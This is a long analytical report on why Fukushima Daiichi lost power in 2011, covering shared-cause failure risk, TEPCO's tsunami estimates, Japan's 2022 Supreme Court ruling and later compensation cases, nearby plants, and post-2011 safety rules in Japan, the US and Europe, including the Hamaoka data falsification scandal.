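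How much this matters depends on h. If the disabling flood came only once in 100,000 years, it would add 0.1 blackouts to the last column instead of 10, and ordinary generator failures would be the larger problem. The case against the plant's layout therefore still depends on an estimate of how likely the flood was.

### Why failure records miss rare floods

Engineers could try to include floods by choosing a larger β, the fraction of failures that have a shared cause, but they normally estimate β from records of past failures. If 5 out of 100 recorded generator failures had a shared cause, β is about 0.05. A cause that never occurred during the recorded period, such as a large flood, does not raise this estimate, however many generators it would disable.

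A short record can miss such a cause. A plant that faced a disabling flood on average once in 1,000 years would have a 96 per cent chance of running for 40 years without one. Records from other plants help in assessing faults that all generators share, such as bad fuel or poor maintenance, but they provide little evidence of how high the sea can reach at one site in Japan.

An NRC study of shared diesel-generator failures used events at US commercial plants from 1980 to 2000. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) extended the regulator's estimates with data up to 2020. The flooding at Fukushima Daiichi happened within that period but doesn't count towards these estimates, because the database covers only US plants.

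The NRC's handbook warns that fitted figures will understate how strongly a design flaw links failures if the flaw has rarely occurred. It also warns analysts not to treat a successful test of the remaining generators as proof that they don't share a fault. Shared failures are rare, so most such tests will succeed even when the fault is present.

The usual models also group similar components that do the same job in the same system, such as two diesel generators. The NRC says its standard models do not include shared failures across different systems, which it calls nonconservative, meaning it can understate the risk. At Fukushima Daiichi, a generator, a battery and a seawater pump would be in separate groups, so the models would treat their failures as independent unless analysts added the flood as a separate event.

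### What the plant's risk assessments left out

TEPCO had not included the flood in its probabilistic safety assessments, which estimated how often various sequences of failures would damage the core. The company made these assessments as part of a safety review of each unit every ten years. The last review of Unit 1, in November 2010, put the frequency of core damage at 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or once in about 26 million years. Station blackout accounted for only 6 per cent of that frequency. The figures for Units 2, 3 and 4 were higher, up to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

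According to the IAEA, these assessments covered only internal events and left out fires and floods inside the plant, earthquakes, tsunamis, accidents in the spent fuel pools, and accidents at more than one unit. They also assumed a 95 per cent chance that grid power would return within 30 minutes, and that a neighbouring unit could supply electricity. Those assumptions are very optimistic for a major earthquake followed by a tsunami, though they may be reasonable for a local fault.

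Japanese rules did not require companies to plan for accidents beyond the design basis. In 1992 the Nuclear Safety Commission described the risk from the country's reactors as sufficiently low and left companies to prepare for severe accidents voluntarily. An IAEA team that visited NISA, the nuclear regulator, in 2007 found "no legal regulations for the consideration of beyond the design basis". NISA had asked companies in 2006 to assess earthquake risk, but TEPCO had not finished its assessment for Fukushima Daiichi when the accident happened.

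The narrow assessments then made people more confident that the plants were safe. When Japanese companies evaluated their new accident measures, they calculated that the measures had cut the frequency of containment failure at reactors like Unit 1 from 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ a year. This result showed only that the measures worked against the accidents the analysts had included.

There were two reasons to doubt the low figures at the time. TEPCO's results were at least 100 times lower than the world average for similar reactors, a difference that the IAEA says warranted investigation. Unit 1 had also already flooded during the 1991 leak, when seawater entered a generator room through the door and cable openings.

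From that incident, the IAEA infers that floods would reach the generators, batteries and switchgear in the turbine building at least once per 1,000 years of operation for each reactor, probably damaging the core. This is a rough estimate based on one event that flooded a single generator room. But even if it were 1,000 times too high, the risk would still be about 26 times the total risk TEPCO reported for Unit 1.

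### Two figures for a large tsunami

TEPCO's 2006 trial calculation was in effect an estimate of h, although the company didn't use it in the risk assessments. *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan* (2006), a paper from TEPCO and an associated company, starts from the premise that a tsunami could exceed the design height. It uses a logic tree whose branches represent different hypotheses. In *Logic-tree Approach for Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis*, Annaka, Satake and Sakakiyama weighted such branches by surveying tsunami and earthquake experts.

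TEPCO's trial calculation put the yearly chance of a tsunami above 10 m at between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, about 26 to 260 times the core damage frequency it later reported for Unit 1. Not every tsunami above 10 m would necessarily have damaged a core, and TEPCO treated the calculation only as a test. Still, judging by these figures, flooding might have been a much larger danger than everything in the company's risk assessment combined.

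In 2001, geologists proposed that tsunamis like the one of 869 strike this coast every 800 to 1,100 years. That interval implies an even higher frequency, with a yearly chance of about 10⁻³, roughly 100 to 1,000 times the trial figure.

The two estimates measure different things, though. The geologists estimated how often a tsunami large enough to leave sand behind reaches a plain north of the plant, while TEPCO, in its trial calculation, estimated how often the water would pass 10 m at the plant itself. TEPCO calculated that a repeat of the 869 tsunami would peak at 9.2 m there.

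Both figures could be right only if at most about one in 100 of these large tsunamis exceeded 10 m at the plant. That seems optimistic, because a wave only 9 per cent higher than the calculated 9.2 m would have exceeded 10 m, and the JSCE method allowed much larger errors at individual places.

The IAEA's main criticisms include the claim that even a basic tsunami risk assessment would have shown a core damage frequency far above the agency's target for existing plants, 10⁻⁴ a year. Of these two figures, the geologists' interval makes that claim plausible, but with TEPCO's trial figure the plant would have met the target. In that case, the assessment would still have identified flooding as the leading danger, but it might not have forced anyone to act.

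TEPCO said it left tsunamis out because the uncertainties were large and no formal method existed. This was partly true. The 2006 paper describes the methods for judging damage to structures and systems as still under development, and in 2008 Sugino and colleagues had not yet applied theirs to a real plant. The IAEA replies that analysts routinely report uncertainties and test how much they affect the result. Leaving tsunamis out had the same effect on the total as giving them a frequency of zero, so it did not avoid the uncertainty.

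### Whether the right height would have been enough

One could object that the shared basements would have been harmless if TEPCO had estimated the tsunami height realistically, because it could then have kept the sea out. TEPCO's 2008 trial calculations showed that its simulations could produce a realistic estimate.

The Onagawa plant supports the objection. Okamoto puts the tsunami there at 13 m, and the ground was still about 1 m above it after sinking 1 m in the earthquake. In 2002, Onagawa's owner had used the JSCE method to estimate a tsunami height of 13.6 m. All three reactors shut down safely, mainly because the ground was high enough, not because the plant's generators and panels were unusually well arranged.

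Onagawa stood on high ground, but water still came in through trenches and disabled two emergency generators at Unit 2. At the Tokai Daini plant, further south, a leak disabled a seawater pump and with it one of the emergency generators while the plant was without grid power. Two other generators kept the reactor cool. Okamoto blames inadequate waterproofing in both cases. A good flood estimate had limited the water to a few leaks, but the plants still needed working backups to deal with them.

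Even a correct estimate of tsunami height would have protected Fukushima Daiichi only from tsunamis. The 1991 leak began inside the building, where a seawall could not have stopped it. The IAEA adds that many pipes in the turbine buildings, including some that carried seawater through the basement, were not of a high safety grade. A severe earthquake could have broken them and flooded the generators and switchgear even without a tsunami.

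The earlier formula shows how the two remedies combine. The flood's contribution to the risk is h × q, where q is the chance that a flood disables everything once it reaches the buildings. Higher ground or a higher wall reduces h, while separating and waterproofing the equipment reduces q. If h is once in 1,000 years, cutting q from 1 to 0.1 reduces the flood's contribution to once in 10,000 years, as would a wall that stops nine in ten of those floods.

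Engineers need a reliable estimate of the largest waves to choose the height of a wall, and TEPCO lacked one. They can separate the equipment without that estimate, as long as they accept that water might get in. Separation does not entirely remove the problem of height, though. Unit 6's surviving generator stood on ground 3 m higher than Units 1 to 4, and a deeper flood might have stopped it too.

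Okamoto is sceptical about how independent designers can make safety systems. He thinks it highly unlikely in general that one cause will disable several power lines, and unrealistic to remove every possible cause. He would rather prepare temporary cables and a way to recharge the batteries than install permanent equipment against such an event. His argument is fair for causes nobody has identified, but weaker for flooding at Fukushima Daiichi, a hazard TEPCO already knew about from the 1991 leak and the 2008 calculations.

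## Whether earlier flood protection would have kept the power on

TEPCO's defenders and critics disagree most sharply about what would have happened if the company had acted on its 2008 tsunami estimate of 15.7 m. Defenders hold that the tsunami of 11 March would have overwhelmed any protection a reasonable engineer would have built beforehand, while critics think that protecting a few rooms from flooding might have been enough to keep the power on.

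TEPCO could have kept cooling Units 1 to 4 without protecting all of the plant's equipment. The seawater pumps on the 4 m ground would almost certainly have failed, and most of the generators needed them for cooling. But generators 2B and 4B were air-cooled, and power links joined Unit 1 to Unit 2 and Unit 3 to Unit 4. In principle, those two generators could have supplied all four units if their switchgear, the downstream panels and the battery rooms had stayed dry.

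### A seawall built to the 2008 estimate

The breakwater that TEPCO's engineers outlined in July 2008 would have cost tens of billions of yen, taken about four years to build, and also required a seawall beside the buildings. If managers had approved it at once, builders would have finished it in mid-2012, more than a year after the tsunami.

TEPCO could have started earlier, because the earthquake headquarters published its warning in July 2002. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Case seeking restoration, etc* (2022), the leading judgment on whether the state shares responsibility for the accident, gives two possible starting dates. The Sendai High Court had held in 2020 that by the end of 2006 the government should have ordered TEPCO to act. A four-year project starting then would have finished about ten weeks before the tsunami. Mamoru Miura, a Supreme Court judge, put the date at around July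 2003, in which case the project would have finished more than three years before the tsunami.

A wall would also have needed to be in the right place. In the 2008 calculation, the sea came over the ends of the site but stayed below the 10 m ground in front of Units 1 to 4. Engineers who followed those results closely would have built a high wall at the ends and a lower one, or none, in the middle. On 11 March the water came over the whole seaward side and reached 14 to 15 m. A wall along that whole side, built to 15.7 m plus a margin, might have kept most of the water out, although water rises when a wave hits a wall.

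The National Research Council notes that protection of this kind might also have required TEPCO to rebuild the seawater intakes and outfalls. Even large defences can fail. Synolakis and Kânoğlu report that the breakwater at Kamaishi cost nearly 1.5 billion dollars, took more than three decades to build and largely crumpled in 2011. Still, a breakwater at Fukushima Daiichi would probably have cost less than a hundredth of the roughly 10 trillion yen in financial assistance that the state had given TEPCO by 2022.

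### Watertight doors and sealed openings

To make a room watertight, engineers estimate how deep the water outside could be, list every door, vent, pipe and cable opening that could let it in, and seal or strengthen each one. Miura thought TEPCO could have finished this work much sooner than a seawall, but he didn't say how long it would take or how much it would cost.

TEPCO already knew how to make parts of a plant watertight. According to the National Research Council, it did this to parts of the buildings at Fukushima Daini after the 2002 tsunami estimate. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that the judges in the shareholders' case pointed to watertight rooms in some parts of the Fukushima plant and at other companies' plants. A higher court later reversed their ruling.

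Whether the doors would have held depends on the water depth TEPCO designed them for. The 2008 calculation put about 2.6 m of water beside Unit 4's reactor building and 2.0 m beside its turbine building. The actual flood was up to 5.5 m deep near the main buildings. Still water 2.6 m deep pushes on a door 1 m wide and 2 m high with a force of about 3.3 tonnes. At 5.5 m, the force is about 9.2 tonnes, nearly three times as much, even without the impact of the wave and its debris. An ordinary safety margin might not have covered that difference. But if TEPCO had designed every door for the highest point in the calculation, 5.7 m above the ground, the doors would have withstood the water pressure.

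Miura noted that investigators found no significant damage to the buildings' outer walls and pillars, and that even with weak shutters the buildings kept some of the water out. Generators 2B and 4B survived inside the common pool building, even though the water outside was close to 5 m deep. TEPCO could have sealed the basement that held their switchgear.

Watertight doors alone would not have kept the water out, because it also entered by other routes, such as the low air intake at Unit 3. Staff would have had to keep the doors shut too, and the door at Unit 1's loading dock had been left open.

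### Generators, panels and trucks on higher ground

The National Research Council lists several changes that would have disrupted the plant less than work on the harbour. TEPCO could have raised the generators, batteries and switchgear, or installed extra backup equipment higher up the site, where there was ground at about 30 m. The council gives no costs or building times for these changes. It thinks they would not necessarily have protected the plant, but might have reduced the damage and given the operators more time.

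Wave height would hardly have mattered for generators on high ground, since no estimate put the sea anywhere near 30 m at this site. But a generator on the hill is useless if the panel it feeds is under water, as happened with generators 2B and 4B. TEPCO would have had to move the switchgear too, or keep at least one panel in each pair of units dry.

Generator trucks and spare cable stored on the hill would have needed no construction, so TEPCO could have had them ready soonest and probably at the lowest cost. But crews need time to connect them. At Unit 5, workers used a link TEPCO had prepared years earlier and still did not finish until at least 13 hours after the flood. Unit 1's core was damaged within about three to six hours of losing power, so trucks would probably have restored power too late there unless the staff had rehearsed connecting them. Portable batteries might have helped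 sooner, by powering the instruments and the isolation condenser's outer valves.

Crews had much longer to restore power to Units 2 and 3. Koichi Kusano, another of the Supreme Court judges, pointed out that Unit 3's batteries ran its cooling for around 35 hours, and that work to connect a power truck there started very late because crews and materials had gone to Units 1 and 2. If trucks and cable had already been on site, crews would have had a good chance of getting power to Unit 3 in time.

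No single measure was certain to save all three reactors. The most promising combination seems to be sealing the battery rooms and switchgear and keeping trucks as a second source of power. TEPCO could have completed both measures in the two and a half years after July 2008, and neither depended on stopping the wave at the shore.

### The Supreme Court's ruling of June 2022

On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable to residents for failing to make TEPCO protect the plant. Under the State Redress Act, the residents had to show that the government's inaction was extremely unreasonable and that action would have prevented the harm. Three of the four judges decided the case on the second condition, without ruling on whether the government should have foreseen the flood. They reasoned as follows:

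1. Before the accident, Japanese nuclear plants dealt with tsunamis by keeping the site dry, with a seawall or breakwater if the ground was too low.
2. If the government had ordered TEPCO to act on the 2002 warning, TEPCO would therefore probably have built a wall against the tsunami it calculated in 2008. That calculation was reasonable and already included a safety margin.
3. The real earthquake was far larger, at 9.1 instead of 8.2 on a scale based on the size of the tsunami. The water near the buildings was up to 5.5 m deep instead of 2.6 m, and it came from the east as well as the southeast.
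4. A wall designed mainly to stop water from the southeast would probably have let in a large amount of it, so a similar accident could well have happened anyway.

The second step matters most because the majority asked what TEPCO would probably have built and did not find that watertight doors would have failed. The ruling is therefore strong evidence against relying on a wall designed around the 2008 results, but it offers little evidence about whether sealed rooms would have worked.

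The presiding judge, Hiroyuki Kanno, defended this approach in a separate opinion. He wrote that no expert before the accident seemed to have argued seriously for protection in addition to a wall, and that nobody had shown watertight doors to be a reliable defence against tsunamis. He compared the state to a hospital or railway that lacks equipment no other has yet adopted. Even so, he found it hard not to feel that both TEPCO and the government had been "excessively slow".

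Kanno's argument is reasonable as a rule about negligence, but the history is less clear than he suggests. Synolakis and Kânoğlu write that the 1993 Okushiri tsunami sent an 11 m flood over a 4.5 m seawall in places. They quote the Japanese researchers Shuto and Fujima, who thought this called for "serious reflection" on a policy that relied mainly on structures. That lesson concerned coastal towns, but nuclear engineers could have applied it too.

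The courts also disagreed over who bore the burden of proof. In 2020 the Sendai High Court presumed that the residents' proposed measures would have worked, because they were reasonably specific and the state had not shown that they would fail. The Supreme Court rejected this presumption. Nobody can test how the measures would have performed in the tsunami, so the outcome of the case depends heavily on who bears the burden.

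### The dissent, and the smaller tsunami

Miura dissented, arguing that the law required protection against even extremely rare disasters and that no law or guideline required companies to rely on a seawall. As far as he could tell, the government had never licensed a reactor on the assumption that a wall would keep its site dry. On this view, a seawall was as new a solution as watertight rooms, so established practice gave no reason to prefer it.

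TEPCO's estimate had risen from 3.1 m in the original permit to 15.7 m in 2008, about five times as high. After an error of that size, Miura thought, nobody should have trusted a wall built for the new estimate to be enough. One flood could disable all the emergency power at Units 1 to 4, so TEPCO needed watertight protection while it built the wall and as another layer afterwards. He answered Kanno's point about experts by noting that TEPCO had apparently not published its estimate, so experts had little chance to discuss it.

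Miura concluded that the accident would probably not have happened with earlier flood protection. His case for watertight protection is the stronger of the two on what a careful operator should have done. It is less secure on what would have happened, because he relied on a safety margin large enough to cover twice the calculated depth and offered no calculation to show that TEPCO would have chosen such a margin.

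Kusano agreed with the majority but added an unusual argument. He asked what would have happened if TEPCO had done nothing and the tsunami had been only as large as the 2008 calculation. His answer was that the plant would probably have survived:

- The earthquake would have shaken the ground much less, as in 1896, so the plant would have kept its grid power.
- Units 1 and 2 stood furthest from where the water would enter the 10 m ground, and most of their electrical equipment would probably have stayed dry.
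- Unit 3 was drawing its grid power through Unit 2 that day because of construction work.
- Unit 4's fuel was in its storage pool, where it stayed under water in 2011 even though nobody added any for more than eight days.

Protection built to the 2008 estimate would have been too weak for the actual tsunami and unnecessary for the smaller one it was designed for. Kusano himself wrote that he was "filled with horror" at how much the outcome depended on chance, such as the temporary connection at Unit 3. His reconstruction also treats the calculated depths as fairly exact. The reconstruction may be enough to break the legal link between the state's inaction and the harm, but an engineer could not have used it in 2008 to justify leaving the plant unprotected.

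### Compensation cases since 2022

Later courts have followed the majority. In March 2024 the Sendai High Court, which had once blamed the state, dismissed another group's appeal against the state and adjusted the sums TEPCO owed (*各損害賠償請求控訴事件*, 2024).

The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026) reports that 176 evacuees in Hokkaido settled with TEPCO at the Sapporo High Court on 18 August 2026 and gave up their claim against the state. The company apologised and paid an undisclosed sum, which the evacuees' lawyers called "not sufficient".

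On 2 September 2026 the Osaka District Court ruled on a claim by 221 people from 79 households. The judges held that regulation could hardly have prevented the accident, so the state owed nothing, according to the Xinhua report *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026). They ordered TEPCO to pay some of the plaintiffs about 90 million yen in total, roughly 3 per cent of the 2.9 billion yen claimed. The plaintiffs said they would appeal.

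The Tokyo District Court reached a similar result on 28 October. It dismissed the claim against the state and ordered TEPCO to pay 212 people a little over 63 million yen, an average of about 300,000 yen each, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

Caixin also dates a Sendai High Court ruling to 16 October but does not give the result. The plaintiffs were residents of Tsushima, a district of the town of Namie that became a "difficult-to-return" zone after the accident. *故郷きれいにして返せ/津島原発訴訟原告団が東京集会/岩渕・山添氏が連帯* (2026), in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper Shimbun Akahata, describes a meeting at the Diet four days later, where the plaintiffs demanded that those responsible clean up their land and return it.

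These cases add little evidence about whether protection would have worked. Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for damage even if it was not negligent, so an order for TEPCO to pay doesn't show that better doors would have saved the plant. The rulings in the state's favor largely repeat the 2022 reasoning, so they are not independent findings.

### Onagawa, Fukushima Daini and Tokai Daini

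The tsunami also struck three other nuclear plants on this coast. The heights below come from the National Research Council, and most of the counts of surviving equipment come from Synolakis and Kânoğlu. Heights at Tokai Daini are above mean sea level, and the others are above O.P.

| Plant | Wave height | Main ground level | Emergency generators | Power that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | 13 m | 14.8 m | 14.8 m | One of five grid lines; six of eight generators |
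| Fukushima Daiichi | 13 m | 10 m (Units 1–4), 13 m (Units 5–6) | 2 m (Units 1–5) | No grid line; one of thirteen generators |
| Fukushima Daini | 9 m | 12 m | 3 m | One of four grid lines; three of twelve generators |
| Tokai Daini | 5.4 m | 8 m | 8 m | No grid line; two of three generators |

Onagawa was the closest of the four plants to the epicentre, about 80 km away compared with 150 km for Fukushima Daiichi. Its three reactors had shut down and cooled below boiling point by the next morning. The designers had put the seawater pump motors high up in pits about 100 m from the harbour, and the main ground stayed dry. This is the best evidence that building high enough protects a plant from flooding, although the margin was only about a metre after the ground sank. Nobody knows how Onagawa's equipment would have coped with several metres of water around the buildings.

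Fukushima Daini is the closest comparison to Daiichi because TEPCO owned both plants, they were 12 km apart, and both had seawater pumps at 4 m and generators in low basements. All four of Daini's reactors had been running. Water 2 to 3 m deep surrounded some buildings and disabled most generators and seawater pumps. But one grid line and the batteries kept working, so the operators could still read their instruments and control the cooling.

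Staff at Fukushima Daini kept the reactors cool for 36 hours while others replaced damaged equipment and laid nearly 9 km of temporary cable. Unit 3 still had a working generator and heat-removal pumps, and it reached a safe, cool state on 12 March. The last reactor did so on 15 March. The National Research Council mentions only this one generator, perhaps because it left out those that serve a single emergency pump. Daini shows how much a skilled crew can repair if some power survives. The council warns that the outcome could have been "far worse" if the last grid line had failed too.

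Tokai Daini lost the grid for about two days and depended on its generators. Its operator had recently raised the wall around the seawater pumps. The National Research Council gives the wall's height as 6.1 m, while some other accounts give about 7 m. Both figures probably describe the same wall, because the plant's own datum, Hitachi Point, is about 0.9 m below mean sea level. Measured from sea level, the wall was about 0.7 m higher than the wave. A leak disabled one generator, but the modest wall protected most of the pumps from a wave less than half as high as the one at Fukushima Daiichi.

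All eight reactors operating at these three plants when the earthquake struck kept some AC power and avoided core damage, while the three operating at Fukushima Daiichi lost it and melted down. This supports the view that keeping even a little power could have changed the outcome. Distance from the earthquake does not explain the difference, and neither does the height of the generators, which was almost the same at Daiichi and Daini.

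However, comparing the two plants cannot separate the effects of good design from luck. TEPCO's 2002 estimates of tsunami height were 5.7 m for Daiichi and 5.2 m for Daini, but the actual waves differed by about 4 m. Daini was spared mainly because its wave was smaller and a power line survived, neither of which resulted from TEPCO's planning.

None of the three plants had a thoroughly sealed building with 5 m of water outside, the protection on which the Supreme Court justices disagreed. Daini came closest because TEPCO had made some parts of its buildings watertight. It still lost nine of its twelve generators in much shallower water, which suggests that partial sealing designed for a 5.2 m tsunami would not have been enough at Fukushima Daiichi.

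## What safety rules after 2011 ask for beyond the design basis

After 2011, regulators in Japan, the United States and Europe required better hazard estimates and protection that would still work if those estimates were wrong too, though the regulators differed in how much they emphasized each. Backup equipment helps only if a flood that gets past the plant's walls doesn't also disable it.

### Japan's new way of choosing a design tsunami

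In July 2013 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which had replaced NISA, brought in new rules for commercial reactors. The NRA's *Outline of New Regulatory Requirements For Light Water Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) sets out how a company must choose its design tsunami. Several of the steps close gaps in TEPCO's old estimates:

- The company must consider earthquakes on the plate boundary that rupture all the way up to the trench. The JSCE table had no such source off Fukushima.
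- It must take account of large tsunamis in other countries with similar geology.
- Its design tsunami must run up higher than historical records and tsunami deposits around the site indicate.
- If a government body has already assessed tsunamis nearby, the company must examine why its own assumptions differ and adopt any sound findings. TEPCO would have had to answer the 2002 statement in this way.
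- It must also consider landslides, volcanic eruptions, and combinations such as an earthquake with a landslide.

A company that followed these steps in 2008 could hardly have kept a tsunami estimate of 5.7 m. But the NRA wrote the steps knowing how that estimate had failed, and they still leave the size of the earthquake and the safety margin to expert judgement. The company has to know the yearly probability of a tsunami larger than its design tsunami, but the outline sets no maximum for that probability. The NRA accepts that a larger tsunami could come, calls the remaining danger "residual risks", and tells designers to reduce it as far as feasible, but doesn't define how far that is.

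The new rules also apply to plants that already had a licence, which NISA had no authority to require. According to the NRA's *Enforcement of the New Regulatory Requirements for Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* (2013), its staff review the basic design, construction plan and operating procedures together, then inspect the plant before and after the reactor starts. The company chooses the specific measures and must show that they meet the requirements.

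### Hamaoka: a wall and a set of earthquake waves

The Hamaoka plant, about 200 km west of Tokyo, is in the expected source area of a great Nankai Trough earthquake. Its owner, Chubu Electric, shut the reactors down in 2011 at the government's request and began building a seawall that November.

Chubu Electric first planned an 18 m wall at Hamaoka. In 2012, with construction under way, a government study team estimated that a tsunami there could reach 21 m. *Chubu Electric adding 4 meters to breakwater at Hamaoka nuclear plant* reports that the company raised the planned height to 22 m and expected its tsunami measures to cost almost 150 billion yen in all. The Japan Times (2016) reported that the 1.6 km wall was completed in March 2016. The new estimate had exceeded the original planned height within about a year, and the revised wall was only 1 m higher than that estimate.

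The restart of Units 3 and 4 failed over a different estimate, of how strongly an earthquake could shake the plant. Chubu Electric told the NRA that it had generated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and used the one closest to the average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that a committee of outside lawyers found employees had picked the set they wanted, then selected the other 19 to make it appear closest to the average. A reviewer who recalculated the average would have found nothing wrong, because the employees had manipulated which waves were submitted.

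The committee found false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. It could not judge the other 17 because too few records survived. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that the falsification began by about 2012, a year or so after the Fukushima accident, and that senior managers dismissed whistleblowers' concerns in 2019 and 2021. According to AsiaOne's *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (2026), the NRA suspended its review in December 2025 after a whistleblower's tip prompted months of investigation. The company's leaders had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team handling the application for delays.

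Chubu Electric withdrew both applications in September 2026, and its president and chairman resigned. It expects a special loss of about 380 billion yen this business year, partly because it has written down the value of the plant (Jiji Press, *Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal*, 2026). The loss is about two and a half times the 2012 budget for the plant's tsunami defences. On 26 November the company gave the industry minister an improvement plan and announced disciplinary action against seven former executives (Jiji Press, *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026). According to Japanese media reports cited by Xinhua on 1 December, the NRA's secretariat rated the case at the worst of four levels, and a penalty is likely before the end of the year. The company still plans to apply again.

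The scandal concerned estimates of earthquake shaking, and nobody has shown that Chubu Electric also manipulated its tsunami estimate or that other companies did the same. But it exposes a weakness in any rule that relies on a better estimate. The NRA had far stronger powers than NISA and spent more than a decade on the review, but it still depended on the applicant to report honestly how it had chosen its data.

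Other plants have met the post-2011 rules. World Nuclear News reports that by September 2026, companies had restarted 15 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident, including one at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. AsiaOne reports that 11 were running that month.

### Sealed rooms and dispersed power

Japan's rules also require flood protection behind the seawall. Under the NRA outline, the company must first keep the design tsunami off the ground where important equipment stands, and out of the intake and discharge channels. It must then assume that some water leaks in, and limit how far it can spread. Finally, it must seal the rooms that hold important equipment against flooding, including from indoor pipes and tanks that the earthquake breaks. This last step covers the kind of leak that flooded a generator room at Fukushima Daiichi in 1991.

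The sealed rooms provide a second barrier against a leak or a badly built wall. They provide less independent protection against an error in the tsunami estimate, because engineers use the same design tsunami to calculate the loads on the wall and the amount of water that might reach the doors. If the estimate is much too low, only the safety margins protect the rooms.

The rules for electricity changed more. The NRA compares the old minimum requirements with the new ones:

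| Supply | Before 2013 | Since 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Two circuits, not necessarily independent | Two independent circuits, connected to substations in different places |
| Permanent alternating current | Two diesel generators | Three units |
| Mobile alternating current | None required | Two units |
| Direct current | One permanent system lasting 30 minutes | Two permanent systems and one mobile one, each lasting 24 hours |

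Companies must also store a week's fuel and place switchboards in different locations so that no common cause disables them all. The switchboard rule may matter most, since flooded panels left Units 1 to 4 at Fukushima Daiichi unable to use either the grid or their two undamaged air-cooled generators. Mobile generators and pumps must be kept at least 100 m from the reactor building. Crews must be able to use mobile power to open a relief valve to lower the pressure in the reactor, then inject water with a mobile pump.

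Most of the new requirements had to be met before a reactor could restart, but the NRA allowed five years for permanent backup facilities. In 2015 it changed the start of that period to the date it approved each plant's construction programme, according to Enerdata's *Japan new NRA's safety rules could take restarted nuclear reactors offline*. A company that missed the later deadline still had to shut down its reactor, as Kyushu Electric did with Sendai Unit 1 in March 2020.

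### The American order: start with the power already lost

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put more weight on equipment that would help regardless of what caused a blackout. Its task force reported in July 2011 that American plants posed no imminent risk, but recommended explicit requirements for events beyond the design basis. On 12 March 2012 the NRC ordered every plant to prepare to cope indefinitely without its permanently installed sources of alternating current, according to the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019). A second order required reliable water-level gauges in spent fuel pools.

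The plants' plans have three phases. Operators first rely on installed equipment that needs no alternating current, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. Crews then connect portable pumps and generators stored at the site. Later, heavier equipment arrives from elsewhere, including two national depots that the industry set up in Memphis and Phoenix. Planners can assume the power is lost without knowing how high the water will rise. But the installed equipment has to last until the portable equipment is ready, and at Unit 1 of Fukushima Daiichi crews would have had only a few hours to connect it.

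In 2019 the NRC turned both orders into a permanent rule, 10 CFR 50.155. It estimated that the rule would cost about $110,000 per site, or $7.2 million in total. That estimate mainly covers checking existing arrangements against the new text. The protection itself cost far more, but the plants had already paid for the pumps, generators and storage buildings to comply with the orders.

### Whether a newer flood estimate should bind

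In March 2012 the NRC also asked every plant to reassess its flood and earthquake hazards, and many of the new flood levels were higher than those in the plants' design bases. The commissioners then disagreed over whether the portable equipment had to withstand the new flood levels or only the design-basis ones.

The NRC's staff wanted the rule to account for the new hazards, but on 24 January 2019 commissioners Kristine Svinicki, David Wright and Annie Caputo outvoted Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns and approved a narrower rule. Morgan Lewis' *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019) describes the majority as rejecting large portions of the staff's version. The staff's 2016 draft had also required plants to integrate the new strategies with their existing emergency procedures, but that requirement is not among the final rule's major provisions.

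The rule was still in force in July 2026, according to *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations. It requires a plant to give its portable equipment reasonable protection against natural events as large as those in its design basis. If a plant's design flood is 5 m and its reassessed flood is 7 m, for example, the rule lets the company store its emergency pumps where a 6 m flood would reach them, even though the pumps are meant for events beyond the design basis.

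The majority chose to address the reassessed hazards plant by plant. Under the NRC's usual test, a new requirement for a licensed reactor must improve safety substantially, and by enough to justify its cost. This approach has some merit, since a reassessed flood level is itself uncertain and an expensive change might add little at a plant with plenty of high ground. Even critics of the vote accepted that most of the industry had already dealt with the new hazards.

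Baran and Burns objected that the rule did not require plants to use the newer flood and earthquake data in their plans, as Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule* reports. They have the better argument about independence, because if a plant uses the same old estimate to set the height of its flood protection and to decide how to store its backup equipment safely, one error can defeat both. Voluntary measures may close the gap today, but Japan also relied on them against severe accidents before 2011.

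The NRC may soon change the boundary between design-basis and beyond-design-basis events. In July 2026 it proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules that would add definitions of both, according to its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. If the final definitions depend on how often an event is expected, the rules that apply to extreme floods will depend on their frequency, which is poorly known.

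### Europe and the IAEA: finding the edge

The European Union's stress tests of 2011 and 2012 examined how far an event could exceed a plant's design basis before the plant failed. Operators had to state the flood level at which severe fuel damage would begin, and identify any cliff edges below it, where a slightly higher flood would have much worse effects. They also had to assume that the plant lost its power supplies and its access to cooling water one after another, however improbable that was. For each case, they worked out how long the staff would have before the fuel was damaged.

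National regulators reviewed the operators' answers, and teams from other countries then reviewed the regulators' reports. The European Commission reported in 2012 that staff at four reactors would have less than an hour to restore lost safety functions. It estimated that improvements would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor, or €10 billion to €25 billion across the EU. Each country's regulator decided which of the tests' recommendations to make compulsory.

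France went furthest towards making its backups independent of the original hazard estimates. Its regulator required every plant to have a "hardened safety core", a small group of systems that must keep working in earthquakes and floods more severe than the design basis. Designing this core still requires an estimate of a more extreme event, but the backup no longer fails at the same hazard level as the equipment it replaces.

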